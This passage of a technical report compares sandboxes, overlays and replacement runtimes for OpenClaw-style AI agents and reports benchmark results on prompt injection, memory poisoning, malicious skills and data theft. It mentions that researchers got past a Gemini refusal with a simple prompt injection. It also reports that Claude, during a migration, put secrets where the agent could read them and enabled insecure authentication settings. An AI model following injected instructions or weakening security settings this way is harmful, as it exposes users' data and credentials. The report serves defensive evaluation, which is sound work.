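| Trusted signing keys | Determine whose signatures the gate accepts | Yes, if the agent can't change them |
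| Start-up lock | Prevents later code from changing the protection | Yes, as OpenShell does for its file limits |

An outside program could check every extension before OpenClaw starts and then make the extensions folder read-only. This would prevent the agent from installing an unchecked extension later, but adding each legitimate one would require a restart. It would also solve the loading problem that justifies the fork, without changing OpenClaw's code.

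The classification policy is harder to add from outside. It follows the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules from military computing under which a person can't read data above their clearance and a program can't write data to a place with a lower classification. If the private file were "confidential" and an unknown mail address were "public", the policy would forbid the transfer, even though the record checker would accept it. This component could do the most to prevent the theft, but the model can copy the file's contents into an ordinary message, and an outside layer would have trouble keeping the label on the copied text. Metere's results don't show how well the fork does this, because every block in the main test came from a text filter or the record checker.

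### OpenClaw hardens itself

Metere expected that OpenClaw would never adopt strict rules, because they conflict with its purpose as a personal assistant. The project has since become somewhat stricter, but its defaults are still permissive. It now documents optional message auditing and, since August, an optional list of permitted hosts for commands that run on the gateway's machine. According to its documentation, the list covers only programs that cooperate with the proxy.

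OpenClaw can also run tools in a sandbox or on another machine, without the gateway's credentials. The OpenClaw project argues that putting the whole application in a virtual machine protects the host but leaves the agent loop, chat connections, credentials and shell together inside. This is a fair criticism of simple wrappers, although OpenShell already keeps many credentials outside the sandbox. NemoClaw runs the entire agent inside OpenShell. An operator can instead run only OpenClaw's tools there, but has to configure this separation.

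Another upstream change tracks where text comes from, which the case for replacement runtimes depends on. When a network tool returns text, OpenClaw marks that turn as tainted, a label the project mentions in connection with memory. Text from other tools doesn't trigger the label, so whether the stranger's e-mail does depends on how the assistant fetches mail. This falls far short of CaMeL's separation of the plan from the data, but it shows that the upstream project can add such labels without a fork.

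Separating users from one another has proved harder. Version 2.0, released on 31 August, lets several people work in the same session. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that the developers warn that the sharing controls aren't a security boundary. OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust each other, ideally on separate machines or under separate operating-system accounts.

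OpenClaw Enterprise is the project's attempt to provide this separation. Lin (2026) announced it on 29 September in *OpenClaw Enterprise* as a free, open-source platform for running persistent agents in sensitive environments. It adds a control plane, central software through which an organisation manages its agents and audits what they do. It also supports multi-tenancy, which lets several groups share one installation while remaining separate. The design combines hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work with sandboxes, detailed permissions and reviews by language models. Only the reviews depend on a model's judgement.

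An organisation can replace the harness, model and sandbox with its own products or those of other suppliers. The platform resembles an overlay if the organisation keeps OpenClaw as the harness, and it can stay in place if another harness replaces OpenClaw and its loop. An organisation could therefore set up auditing and permissions now and decide later whether to replace the loop. It would still have to check what each harness supports, because the control plane can't enforce a rule about where text came from if the harness doesn't record that.

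OpenAI started the project and donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation. Red Hat and NVIDIA have joined the development, and OpenAI and Red Hat are running internal pilots. At the announcement, Lin called the platform suitable for pilot work and promised version 1.0 by the end of the year. IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise* reported in October that an architecture showing how the protections fit together was still to come. As of late November 2026, the Foundation does not appear to have released version 1.0. Until independent testers have examined the tenant separation, separate gateways remain the safer choice for groups that must not see each other's data.

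### The sandbox inside Codex

OpenAI built a sandbox into Codex, its programming agent, so users don't have to add one. It restricts the commands that Codex runs, along with any programs those commands start. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains the default limits for a typical software project:

- Codex can write in the project folder, except in sensitive subfolders such as the one with its own settings.
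- It can read almost any file that the user can read.
- Its commands have no network access.

The broad permission to read is a deliberate compromise. Programming tools need libraries and settings from all over the computer, and many would stop working if Codex could read only the project. This permission means a command could open a private file or a stored API key, though it couldn't send either directly to an outside server. Codex users can block particular files, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. NemoClaw starts out stricter, since its agent can't read files outside the sandbox.

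These defaults suit a programming agent better than a mail assistant, which has to reach the mail service. OpenAI also describes a remaining risk that the agent could alter a helper program in the project folder, which the user's editor would later run outside the sandbox. The limits on the agent's commands don't apply to other programs that use files it has changed.

Users can also switch the protection off. The sandbox limits what Codex can do, a separate approval policy sets when it must ask for permission, and the full-access setting removes both. OpenAI's administrators allow its own staff to use only the two sandboxed modes. Other organisations would do well to copy this rule, because otherwise any user can turn the protection off.

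A built-in sandbox can require a lot of work when the operating system lacks suitable features. macOS and Linux have them, but Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why none of the Windows options suited Codex. One was designed for applications whose needs are known in advance. Another created a separate desktop, cut off from the user's files and tools, and was missing from the Home edition. A third would have let other low-privilege programs write to the project folder.

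OpenAI's first prototype limited network access through settings that pointed programs to a dead address. Many ordinary tools followed these settings, but any program could ignore them and connect directly. Wiesen calls this protection advisory, and it has the same weakness as a written rule in a model's context. The current version enforces the limit by running commands under a special Windows account and using the firewall to block that account's outgoing connections. Installing it requires administrator rights, and OpenAI has to maintain two additional programs, one to set up the sandbox and one to run commands in it.

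### Where Anthropic puts the loop

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three designs for different users. On claude.ai, the company's chat website, generated code runs in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code runs on a developer's machine, inside an operating-system sandbox with much the same limits as Codex's. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, uses a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen.

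Anthropic first relied on developers to approve Claude Code's actions. Users accepted about 93% of the approval requests and paid less attention as they accumulated. The sandbox reduced requests by 84%. For Cowork, Anthropic chose a stronger boundary because an office worker may not be able to judge whether a shell command is safe.

Where the agent loop runs affects who can make exceptions to the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can let a command run outside it. Cowork originally avoided this by putting the whole loop inside the virtual machine, where no outside process could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't explain the problem to the user. Anthropic then moved the loop out and kept running the generated code inside.

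Anthropic says moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network connections available to code running inside it. This is plausible for that code, but the virtual machine no longer restricts the loop. Security now depends more on Anthropic's program outside the virtual machine and on which tools it can call there. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers onto the host, where administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

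Some failures occurred before the protection had started. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a malicious project could run code before the user answered. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the answer. Similarly, enclawed-oss starts before OpenClaw's plugins so that its checks are in place before untrusted code runs.

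Another failure closely resembles the running example. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload other files from a Cowork folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's service. Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which accepts only requests that carry that machine's session token. The proxies now check which account receives the data as well as which server. This check wouldn't protect the mail assistant, which would send the private file to the stranger through its owner's real account.

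Claude Managed Agents separates the loop from the tools from the start. It launched in April 2026 as a hosted service, and from May customers could run its sandboxes themselves, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. A private beta that began on 12 November lets customers host the rest too. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* reports that the loop, the session history and the stored credentials stay outside the sandbox, which starts only when a tool needs it.

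In NemoClaw, malicious code in the sandbox runs in the same space as OpenClaw, its memory and its plugins. In Managed Agents, such code can't directly rewrite the session history or the agent loop. For MCP tools and certain other services, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential to each request. Help Net Security advises customers to check how any other service receives its credential before they deploy an agent. The model still reads tool results, so a hostile e-mail can influence its next action despite the separation.

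Even with self-hosting, prompts leave the customer's network because the Claude model runs outside it, whether the customer sends requests to Anthropic or to a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock. The customer also has to maintain the server, its database and the firewall rules, including the list of permitted hosts.

### What matters more than the label

The overlay and replacement labels leave out differences that affect an organisation more directly:

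| Design | Who controls the loop | Where the main checks run | Who maintains the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| enclawed-oss | OpenClaw's code, with Metere's changes | In the agent process | Metere |
| OpenClaw Enterprise | The harness that the organisation chooses | In the control plane and the sandbox | The OpenClaw Foundation and its partners, plus the organisation |
| Codex | OpenAI | In the operating system, for each command | OpenAI |
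| Claude Cowork | Anthropic | In the virtual machine and its proxies | Anthropic |
| Self-hosted Managed Agents | Anthropic's harness on the customer's servers | In the sandbox, credential proxy and firewall | Anthropic for the software, the customer for updates and settings |

A different runtime can take over the agent loop without a new installation. OpenClaw can let the Codex plugin run a turn, but an operator can also set OpenClaw's built-in loop as a fallback. A turn meant for Codex may then run without Codex's own controls, so OpenClaw recommends checking which runtime completed the turn when the difference matters.

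A product's label can also differ from where its checks run. Red Hat tested Managed Agents with OpenShell as the sandbox. For an OpenClaw user, this combination replaces the loop but keeps outside enforcement like NemoClaw's. The organisation could judge the sandbox and the loop separately and might change one without the other.

Maintenance includes the quality of the protective code as well as the speed of updates. Anthropic found that established hypervisors and system-call filters held up in its products while its own additions failed, and it advises caution with custom components. enclawed-oss consists largely of custom components, so an organisation should want more outside review of its code than of a sandbox built on long-tested parts of the operating system.

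## Coverage: which attacks each design stops

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two designs by trying the same 16 attacks on OpenClaw, the NemoClaw overlay, and two replacement runtimes, IronClaw and Nanobot. All 16 succeeded on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw, and 7 on each replacement. The totals favour replacement, but IronClaw did better than NemoClaw because it lacks some features that NemoClaw has. In later tests with other attacks, Nanobot did little better than OpenClaw.

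### How the comparison worked

Pirch and colleagues installed each agent in its own virtual machine and saved a snapshot of the clean system. They restored the snapshot before every test, so a file or memory altered in one attack couldn't affect the next. A script then either installed a malicious skill or communicated with the agent through a messaging account.

An agent's own account of its actions is poor evidence, and the agent may undo a change before anyone looks. The researchers therefore monitored events with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel. The monitor could detect a write to a protected file or a connection to an outside address as it happened. It also followed any programs the agent started, including those in Docker containers.

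An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of up to three trials. The main tests used Qwen 3.5, a model that anyone can download and run. The agents ran with their default settings, except that Nanobot's sandbox was on, as its documentation recommends.

In 11 of the scenarios, the attacker was a "peer", someone the agent accepts as a chat partner. Four relied on a malicious skill, and one relied on a file containing an instruction.

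### Results by category

The table shows the number of successful attacks out of those that applied. An attack didn't apply if the agent lacked a function the attack needed or if something else ruled out a meaningful test.

| Category | What the attacker tried to do | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Make the agent run a command found in a file, or a program that came with a downloaded skill | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
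| Isolation | Read or change another user's data, list other users' accounts, read another skill's data, overwrite memory | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | Overwrite the agent's code or settings, obtain its system prompt, environment variables or stored credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network filtering | Message an outsider, fetch an arbitrary web address | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
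| Logging | Delete log entries, evade the security audit | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| **Total** | | **16 of 16 (100%)** | **11 of 16 (69%)** | **7 of 12 (58%)** | **7 of 15 (47%)** |

Two attacks, reading another user's data and sending a message to an outsider, worked on all four agents. Messaging an outsider is also the last step of the theft in the running example. The agents mainly answer people who write to them, but each one contacted a third party when asked.

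OpenClaw's result surprised the researchers, because the project publishes a threat model and enforces some policies. They blame its many features and immature code. Its security audit, for instance, recognised a risky function written one way but missed equivalent forms.

OpenClaw's maintainers could object that they design for one trusted person per agent, so the 11 peer scenarios fall outside what they promise. That is fair for an assistant with a single owner, but a team that shares an agent in a group chat still needs protection in those scenarios. The objection also doesn't apply to the scenarios with malicious skills.

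### What the wrapper stopped and what it inherited

NemoClaw blocked five attacks: overwriting the agent's code, changing its settings, reading a secret from its environment variables, taking a credential from the home folder and fetching an arbitrary web address. All five depend on files, processes or connections that a sandbox can restrict, whatever OpenClaw's model outputs.

All five isolation attacks still succeeded under NemoClaw, which inherited these failures from OpenClaw. NemoClaw puts a boundary around OpenClaw as a whole, so every user's conversation, every skill and the agent's memory are inside it. If one user asks for another's secret, OpenClaw can look it up and answer through a chat service the policy permits. Overwriting the memory requires only write access to the folder where OpenClaw keeps it, which OpenClaw already has.

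Of the attacks on the sandbox itself, only system prompt extraction succeeded. Pirch and colleagues attribute this to a minor mistake. They describe another minor mistake in IronClaw, which let an attacker change the configuration. The IronClaw mistake is more serious because changing the configuration can disable other protections.

NemoClaw's five blocks would be valuable to someone who runs an agent on a laptop full of private files, but they would give a team that shares one agent little protection from its own members.

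### How much comes from missing features

Four of the 16 attacks did not apply to IronClaw, and all four succeeded on NemoClaw. They account for the whole difference between the two products' totals. Only 12 attacks applied to all four agents, and on those the results are:

- OpenClaw: 12 succeeded
- NemoClaw: 7
- IronClaw: 7
- Nanobot: 4

The four attacks that don't apply to IronClaw all involve skills, so it helps to compare attacks through skills or files separately from attacks by a peer. Of the 11 peer attacks, seven worked on IronClaw, six on NemoClaw and three on Nanobot. Of the five attacks through skills or files, all worked on NemoClaw, and all four that applied to Nanobot worked there. Only one applied to IronClaw, and it failed. Based on these results, an organisation worried mainly about malicious skills would choose IronClaw, and one worried about people in its chat channels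 would choose Nanobot.

Leaving out a feature protects against attacks that rely on it, and an organisation that never needed the feature loses nothing. But an organisation that doesn't need third-party skills could also stay with OpenClaw and not install any, which would remove much of the same risk without a migration.

Missing features explain less of Nanobot's lead. Of the 15 attacks that applied to it, 7 succeeded, compared with 10 on NemoClaw. The sandbox setting probably explains more, since Nanobot blocked all five sandboxing attacks with its sandbox on, while OpenClaw's optional sandbox was off. The test therefore doesn't show how Nanobot compares with OpenClaw when OpenClaw's sandbox is on.

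### Limits of the May comparison

Pirch and colleagues used default settings, arguing that software should be secure without expert configuration. Their results are therefore a good guide to what a typical user gets. An organisation with its own security staff would probably set stricter rules and could get better results from any of the four.

The percentages are shares of the 16 scenarios, not probabilities that an attack will succeed. The scenarios are meant to cover the main components of an agent, and each counts equally, so listing other users' accounts has the same weight as rewriting the agent's code. NemoClaw would have scored better with more scenarios about host files and fewer about shared conversations. An attack that worked once in three trials also counts the same as one that worked every time.

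In most of the attacks, someone directly told the agent to do the harmful thing, and none used the longer chains that a determined attacker might. Only the command in a file resembles the stranger's e-mail, because in both cases the agent finds an instruction in material that its user asked it to read. IronClaw was the only one of the four to resist it, which is encouraging, though this was a single scenario.

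Pirch and colleagues also didn't measure whether the protection that stopped an attack would have stopped the agent from doing ordinary work.

### Running a replacement inside an overlay

IronClaw and NemoClaw failed in partly different ways, so an organisation might combine them by running IronClaw inside the OpenShell sandbox. Their separate results can be used to estimate how much this could achieve. The table sorts the 12 attacks that applied to both.

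| Result | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Succeeded on both (5) | Reading another user's data, changing another user's data, listing other users' accounts, messaging an outsider, deleting log entries |
| Succeeded only on NemoClaw (2) | Running a command found in a file, obtaining the system prompt |
| Succeeded only on IronClaw (2) | Changing the agent's settings, fetching an arbitrary web address |
| Failed on both (3) | Overwriting the agent's code, reading environment variables, taking a stored credential |

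If the combination stopped every attack that either product stopped alone, five of the 12 attacks would still succeed, compared with seven on each product separately. This is an inference from separate tests, because Pirch and colleagues did not test the two together. The real combination could do worse if IronClaw needed access that the sandbox normally denies, or better if the operator added rules that neither product has by default.

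The five remaining attacks all come from a peer, and they use the agent's conversations, outgoing messages and logs. Adding a second layer with the same gaps wouldn't stop them. Giving each person a separate agent would prevent the three attacks between users. A list of permitted recipients would block messages to outsiders, and copying the logs to a machine the agent can't reach would preserve the deleted entries. An organisation could take all three measures and keep OpenClaw.

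By the same calculation, Nanobot inside the sandbox would still fail to stop six of 15 attacks. Four of the six come through skills or files, where both products are weak. Combining products is worthwhile mainly when their weaknesses differ.

### The model can matter as much as the runtime

Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. IronClaw's results hardly changed, with 7 attacks succeeding with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6 with GPT-5.5. The number of successful attacks against OpenClaw fell from 16 to 9 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 with GPT-5.5.

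With GPT-5.5, fewer attacks succeeded on OpenClaw than on IronClaw, but this doesn't make OpenClaw the safer runtime. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused one attack on IronClaw, the researchers got past the refusal with a simple prompt injection, but to save money they didn't refine the failed attacks on OpenClaw. They conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. Their figures support this for IronClaw but are hard to reconcile with it for OpenClaw, at least for an attacker who gives up after a refusal.

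In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, a larger test from June, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined the model and the runtime together. They ran 406 attacks on three runtimes with five models. They planted fake credentials with unique markers and checked nine places where a marker might turn up, including the agent's replies, memory and logs. For other attacks, they checked whether a planted instruction survived a restart or whether text in a document changed what the agent did.

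The third runtime tested, alongside OpenClaw and NemoClaw, was SeClaw, a streamlined derivative of OpenClaw with added defences. SeClaw runs in place of OpenClaw, so this report counts it as a replacement runtime. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 67.2 | 68.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 21.9 |
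| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 45.1 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 20.9 |
| **Average** | **53.5** | **51.7** | **34.9** |

An OpenClaw user with GPT-5.4 could have cut the attack success rate from 69.7% to 21.9% by moving to SeClaw, or by keeping OpenClaw and switching to Claude Opus 4.6. Doing both would have lowered it almost no further. The model is much easier to change than the runtime, so it makes sense to try changing the model first. Even the best combination let one attack in five succeed.

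With Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeClaw's overall rate was almost the same as OpenClaw's, but prompt injections succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 58% on OpenClaw. Niu and colleagues link such changes to the way SeClaw structures its tool calls. When OpenClaw sent a notification as free text, Gemini tended to mask the credentials. SeClaw's notification tool has a required message field, and Gemini filled it with the real credentials. A new defence can thus weaken a model's existing safe behaviour, which is a reason to test a runtime with the model that will run in it.

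### Why the wrapper gained so little in June

NemoClaw improved on OpenClaw by less than two percentage points on average. Niu and colleagues conclude that coarse sandboxing contributes little unless something also checks each operation. Their evidence supports this for the attacks they chose, most of which never had to leave the sandbox. The fake credentials were in the agent's workspace, where it could read them. A simulator inside the container replaced Gmail, Google Drive and other Google services and recorded what the agent sent, so a stolen credential could count as a leak without passing NemoClaw's network filter.

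The result is consistent with the May comparison, in which NemoClaw protected the host but failed inside OpenClaw. The result is a reasonable estimate of how little a wrapper does to stop data from leaking through permitted services, but it doesn't measure protection against connections to a stranger's server or searches of the owner's other files.

Plugins hidden in skills caused the clearest failure, because a plugin's code runs without involving the model. All 20 of these attacks succeeded on OpenClaw and NemoClaw with every model, but none succeeded on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins that come with skills.

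This advantage also comes from a missing feature, and SeClaw's users lose a way to extend the agent. Without the plugin attacks, SeClaw would still lead OpenClaw by about 14 percentage points, down from about 19 (calculated from the published averages). Six more attacks were impossible because they targeted settings that SeClaw doesn't have.

SeClaw's improvement over OpenClaw varied widely across the attacks that its other defences target. SeClaw did only about one percentage point better on attacks that its memory audit should catch, six points better on those that its filter for hostile input should catch, and 28 points better on those that its restrictions on what skills may do should prevent. These figures compare whole runtimes, so they can't isolate what each defence contributed. They still suggest that the number of protections on a feature list is a poor basis for choosing a product.

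### Poisoned memory and lost usefulness

In October, *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) filled two gaps in the May comparison. All its attacks come through material the agent reads, such as e-mails, web pages and files, and it measures how often the agent still completes its user's task. Half of its main cases test whether hostile text can get into the agent's lasting files, as when the assistant copies the stranger's sentence into its notes. The other half start with poisoned files and test whether the agent then does harm.

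For every runtime, the table averages the published results for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It leaves out the fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because NemoClaw couldn't run with it. ZeroClaw is another replacement runtime.

| Runtime | Files poisoned | Tasks completed | Harm from poisoned files | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 69% | 77% | 68% | 71% |
| NemoClaw | 56% | 74% | 51% | 54% |
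| Nanobot | 62% | 78% | 68% | 73% |
| ZeroClaw | 31% | 70% | 34% | 58% |
| SeClaw | 12% | 48% | 10% | 47% |

NemoClaw did moderately better than OpenClaw in both halves, but with poisoned files it also completed far fewer tasks. Nanobot, which had the lowest rate in May, was close to OpenClaw here. The agents had their default settings, so Nanobot's sandbox was presumably off. Even if it had been on, it would have done little about notes that the agent is supposed to write. Moving to a replacement runtime doesn't alone protect an agent's memory.

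SeClaw stopped most attacks but completed only about half of the tasks. ZeroClaw is a better compromise because its poisoning rate was less than half of OpenClaw's, while its task completion rate was only seven percentage points lower. But its protection depended heavily on the model. Poisoning succeeded in 11% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 63% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Users have to switch on SeClaw's Docker sandbox themselves, according to the set-up instructions in SaFo Lab's *SeClaw*, so a test with default settings probably ran without it. If so, SeClaw's low rates come from checks in the runtime and from functions it lacks. An overlay like NemoClaw can't easily add those checks or remove those functions.

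SeClaw may complete more than 48% of tasks in ordinary work, because an agent that stops when it notices hostile text fails the task. An agent that gives up early for an unrelated reason never reaches the hostile text, yet its failure counts as a blocked attack. Running the same tasks without attacks would help distinguish these two kinds of failure.

The case selection also favours OpenClaw's competitors. Li and colleagues tested their generated attacks on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro and kept those that worked. This raises OpenClaw's rate but can't explain the whole gap, because without DeepSeek the rates are still 63% and 57% for OpenClaw, against 8% and 9% for SeClaw. Some of the researchers also have an interest in the outcome. SaFo Lab, which makes SeClaw, hosts the project's code, and two of the researchers work at NVIDIA, which makes NemoClaw.

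Another 30 cases in the benchmark are closer to the mail theft, because hostile text hijacks the agent within a single session. Li and colleagues give results only for the two programming agents they tested. These attacks succeeded 23% of the time on Codex and 17% on Claude Code. It is still unknown how often the stranger's e-mail would work on NemoClaw compared with SeClaw or ZeroClaw.

### Gaps in the evidence

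None of the three comparisons includes an in-process overlay such as SecureClaw or PRISM. Liu and colleagues compared several of these overlays, but they used their own attacks and a different model, GLM-5, so nobody can yet rank overlays against sandboxes and replacements. The two later comparisons also omit IronClaw.

The software has also changed since Pirch and colleagues tested an April version of OpenClaw and version 0.24 of IronClaw. OpenClaw has reached version 2.0, and NEAR AI has rebuilt IronClaw. The researchers reported the weaknesses they found to all four developers, so the current versions may resist some of the attacks. The researchers plan to publish their test cases once a venue accepts the paper. An organisation could then repeat the attacks on the versions and settings it intends to use, and add its own everyday tasks to see how much of that work each product blocks.

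## Compatibility: what an existing deployment keeps and loses

An OpenClaw installation that a team has used for some months includes skills and plugins, messaging channels, memory and identity files, scheduled jobs, credentials and model settings. The staff have also learned how to work with it. Hardening can break any of this, even if OpenClaw's own code doesn't change.

The table's NemoClaw column draws mainly on NVIDIA's *Install OpenClaw Plugins*, *Choose Messaging Channels* and *Backup and Restore Workspace Files*. The NanoClaw column draws on NanoClaw's *Migrate from v1 or OpenClaw* and Tessl's *Migrate from OpenClaw*, a registry copy of the migration skill. The in-process column follows from the design of overlays such as SecureClaw and PRISM, which leave the existing installation in place.

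| Part | In-process overlay | Out-of-process overlay (NemoClaw) | Replacement (NanoClaw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Stay, but a hook may block some of their tool calls | Keep their format, but may need new paths, programs or permitted hosts | Keep their format, and the team copies them across |
| Plugins | Stay | Run inside the sandbox, but downloading one needs a network rule | Have no direct route; a NanoClaw skill or an MCP server may do the same job |
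| Messaging channels | Stay connected | Six supported, three of them experimental | Telegram, Discord and Slack tokens carry over; WhatsApp needs a new QR scan |
| Memory and identity files | Stay, though SecureClaw adds directives to SOUL.md | Survive a restart, but not the deletion of the sandbox | Need sorting into instructions and memory for each agent |
| Scheduled jobs | Continue | Move with OpenClaw's files, but can't reach unlisted hosts | Become NanoClaw tasks, which run in separate sessions |
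| Credentials | Stay where OpenClaw keeps them | Need registering with OpenShell, which gives the agent placeholders | API keys go into a vault and channel tokens into a settings file |
| Model settings | Stay | Need choosing again during set-up | Need setting again for each agent |
| Staff habits | May include new approval requests | Include managing channels and approving hosts from outside the sandbox | Include new commands; containers replace approval of individual commands |

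### Testing "zero code changes"

At OpenShell's launch, NVIDIA said users could start a sandbox with one command and run OpenClaw, Claude Code or Codex unmodified, with "zero code changes". This is true of the source code, and it is an advantage because nobody has to rewrite a skill or plugin for a different runtime. But OpenShell changes which files, programs and hosts an agent can reach, and the agent's behaviour depends on those too.

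Joshua8 AI's *Migrating a Fully Customized OpenClaw Deployment into NVIDIA NemoClaw* describes a difficult case from 17 March 2026. The assistant had 20 custom skills, two local plugins and more than 30 environment variables, which are settings and secrets that programs read when they start. It controlled a smart home, watched security cameras and used language models running on its owner's network. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the migration work, which still took over three hours. OpenClaw's code didn't need to change, but much else did:

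- OpenClaw's folder had a new location, so Claude rewrote the absolute paths in the configuration.
- A program for summarising text and some code libraries had been in system folders that the sandbox makes read-only. Claude had to put them elsewhere and tell OpenClaw where to find them.
- OpenShell's upload command skipped files that the project had told its version-control software to ignore. These included credentials and most of one plugin.
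- The network policy needed about 30 groups of permitted hosts. Each group also had to name the programs that could use it, which Claude discovered only after the proxy had refused the requests.

The migration then failed because OpenShell 0.0.7 blocked every connection to a private network address, even if the policy allowed it. The assistant could no longer reach its models, the smart home or the cameras. No configuration could fix this, and four attempted workarounds failed. OpenClaw started normally inside the sandbox with all its skills in place, but it had no model to run them.

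This is one user's experience with a very early version, so it doesn't show how often migrations fail. Joshua8 AI expected assistants that use cloud models to work but had not confirmed this. An organisation that runs its own models should test the connection to them before moving anything else.

The same migration also gave up some of the protection it was meant to add. Claude put all the secrets in a file inside the sandbox, where the agent could read them, and turned on two OpenClaw settings, `allowInsecureAuth` and `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth`, whose names suggest they weaken authentication. A team rushing to restore a broken skill could easily make the same compromises. NVIDIA now tells users to keep plugin credentials in OpenShell and out of ordinary files.

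A skill can also break because the sandbox lacks a program it needs. NemoClaw removes programs such as compilers and netcat, a tool for testing network connections, from its sandbox image (NVIDIA, 2026). This leaves an attacker with fewer tools, but a skill that compiles software during installation will fail. OpenAI kept Codex's read access broad to avoid this kind of breakage.

A broken skill doesn't always produce an error. If the assistant can't reach a website, the model may answer from memory or try another source, and the reply may look normal. Scheduled jobs are a further risk because nobody is available to approve a new host at three in the morning. A team should therefore test each skill on an ordinary task, compare the result with the old installation's, and check the proxy's log for refused connections.

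NVIDIA has removed some of these obstacles. An earlier edition of its *Install OpenClaw Plugins* told users to build each plugin into a custom sandbox image. OpenClaw's own plugin commands now work inside the sandbox, and installed plugins survive a rebuild. By June, NVIDIA had also listed a procedure for migrating an existing installation's data. "Zero code changes" was always true of OpenClaw's code, and these improvements make it more accurate for the migration as a whole.

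### Channels and daily work under NemoClaw

OpenClaw supports more than 24 messaging channels, according to the third-party reference site Claw Planet. NemoClaw supports Telegram, Discord, Slack, WeChat, WhatsApp and Microsoft Teams. NVIDIA calls the last three experimental and doesn't recommend them for production use. Teams also requires a publicly reachable web address, which some organisations won't want to open for an agent. An organisation that uses Signal or Matrix may have to rule out NemoClaw on channel support alone.

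Staff also have to give up some familiar commands. OpenClaw's own command for adding a channel still exists inside the sandbox, but its changes disappear when someone rebuilds the sandbox, so NVIDIA tells users to run a NemoClaw command on the host instead. Network approvals stay in OpenShell's terminal even when staff talk to the agent through Telegram, so somebody has to watch both.

Giving the agent access to another host folder requires creating a new sandbox. NVIDIA's *Ready-to-run application examples for your NemoClaw sandbox* recommends sharing a copy of the project instead of the original. That is good advice, but someone must then move the agent's finished work back to the original.

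Deleting a sandbox permanently deletes its memory and identity files, so the team needs a backup first. The team can avoid this loss, the most serious one, by using the rebuild command instead of deleting sandboxes by hand, because the command makes a backup automatically. According to NVIDIA's *How do I upgrade an AI coding agent's sandbox* (2026), it also strips credentials from the backup, restores the workspace and runs OpenClaw's health check.

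### Moving to NanoClaw

NanoClaw's developers found no fixed way to convert an OpenClaw installation into a NanoClaw one, so they wrote the migration as a guided conversation. A coding agent such as Claude Code finds the old installation, explains what it contains and proposes where each part should go. The user approves the changes. According to NanoClaw's *Migrate from OpenClaw*, the agent records every decision in a file so it can resume after an interruption.

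Skills are the easiest part to move because both runtimes use the same file format, so NanoClaw can read existing skills. A skill may still fail if its instructions refer to a program that NanoClaw's container lacks or to a tool that has a different name in NanoClaw.

Memory takes more judgement to migrate. OpenClaw's identity files mix rules of behaviour with background information, which NanoClaw keeps separate. The user can copy the daily memory files as they are, have the agent condense them or leave them behind. Copying preserves the most, but someone has to add an index and links so that NanoClaw's agent can find the files. Condensing makes the archive easier to use but may lose details that seemed unimportant at the time.

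The move can also change which chat groups share a memory. In OpenClaw, all the groups assigned to one agent share its memory and personality. NanoClaw lets the user keep that arrangement or give each group a separate agent. Separate agents would help with the leaks between users that Pirch and colleagues found in OpenClaw, but a group could no longer use what an agent learned in another group.

NanoClaw has no direct equivalent for OpenClaw's webhooks (automatic messages between web services), speech output or the artificial delay that makes replies seem human. It also replaces approval of individual commands with container isolation, which protects the host from a bad command. But a team that used approvals to check outgoing messages would need another way to check them.

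The migration ends with an automated test that checks only whether credentials go to the right place and job schedules convert correctly, so a skill may be broken even if the test passes.

The migration also needs care because the coding agent reads a year of notes while it has access to the old installation's credentials. If the assistant in the running example has copied the stranger's sentence into those notes, the coding agent will read it too. Tessl displays a scan in which the security company Snyk rates the migration skill as high risk and advises users to review it first. A cautious team would search the notes for suspicious instructions and keep the credentials elsewhere until the notes have moved.

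### Moving to IronClaw or Hermes

IronClaw 0.24.0, the version that Pirch and colleagues tested, includes an OpenClaw importer for memory, conversation history, settings and credentials. A dry run shows what the importer would bring over before it writes anything. The importer's statistics have no category for skills, plugins, channels or scheduled jobs, so a team will probably have to set those up by hand. In a move to NanoClaw, by contrast, skills are the easiest part to transfer and memory needs the most judgement.

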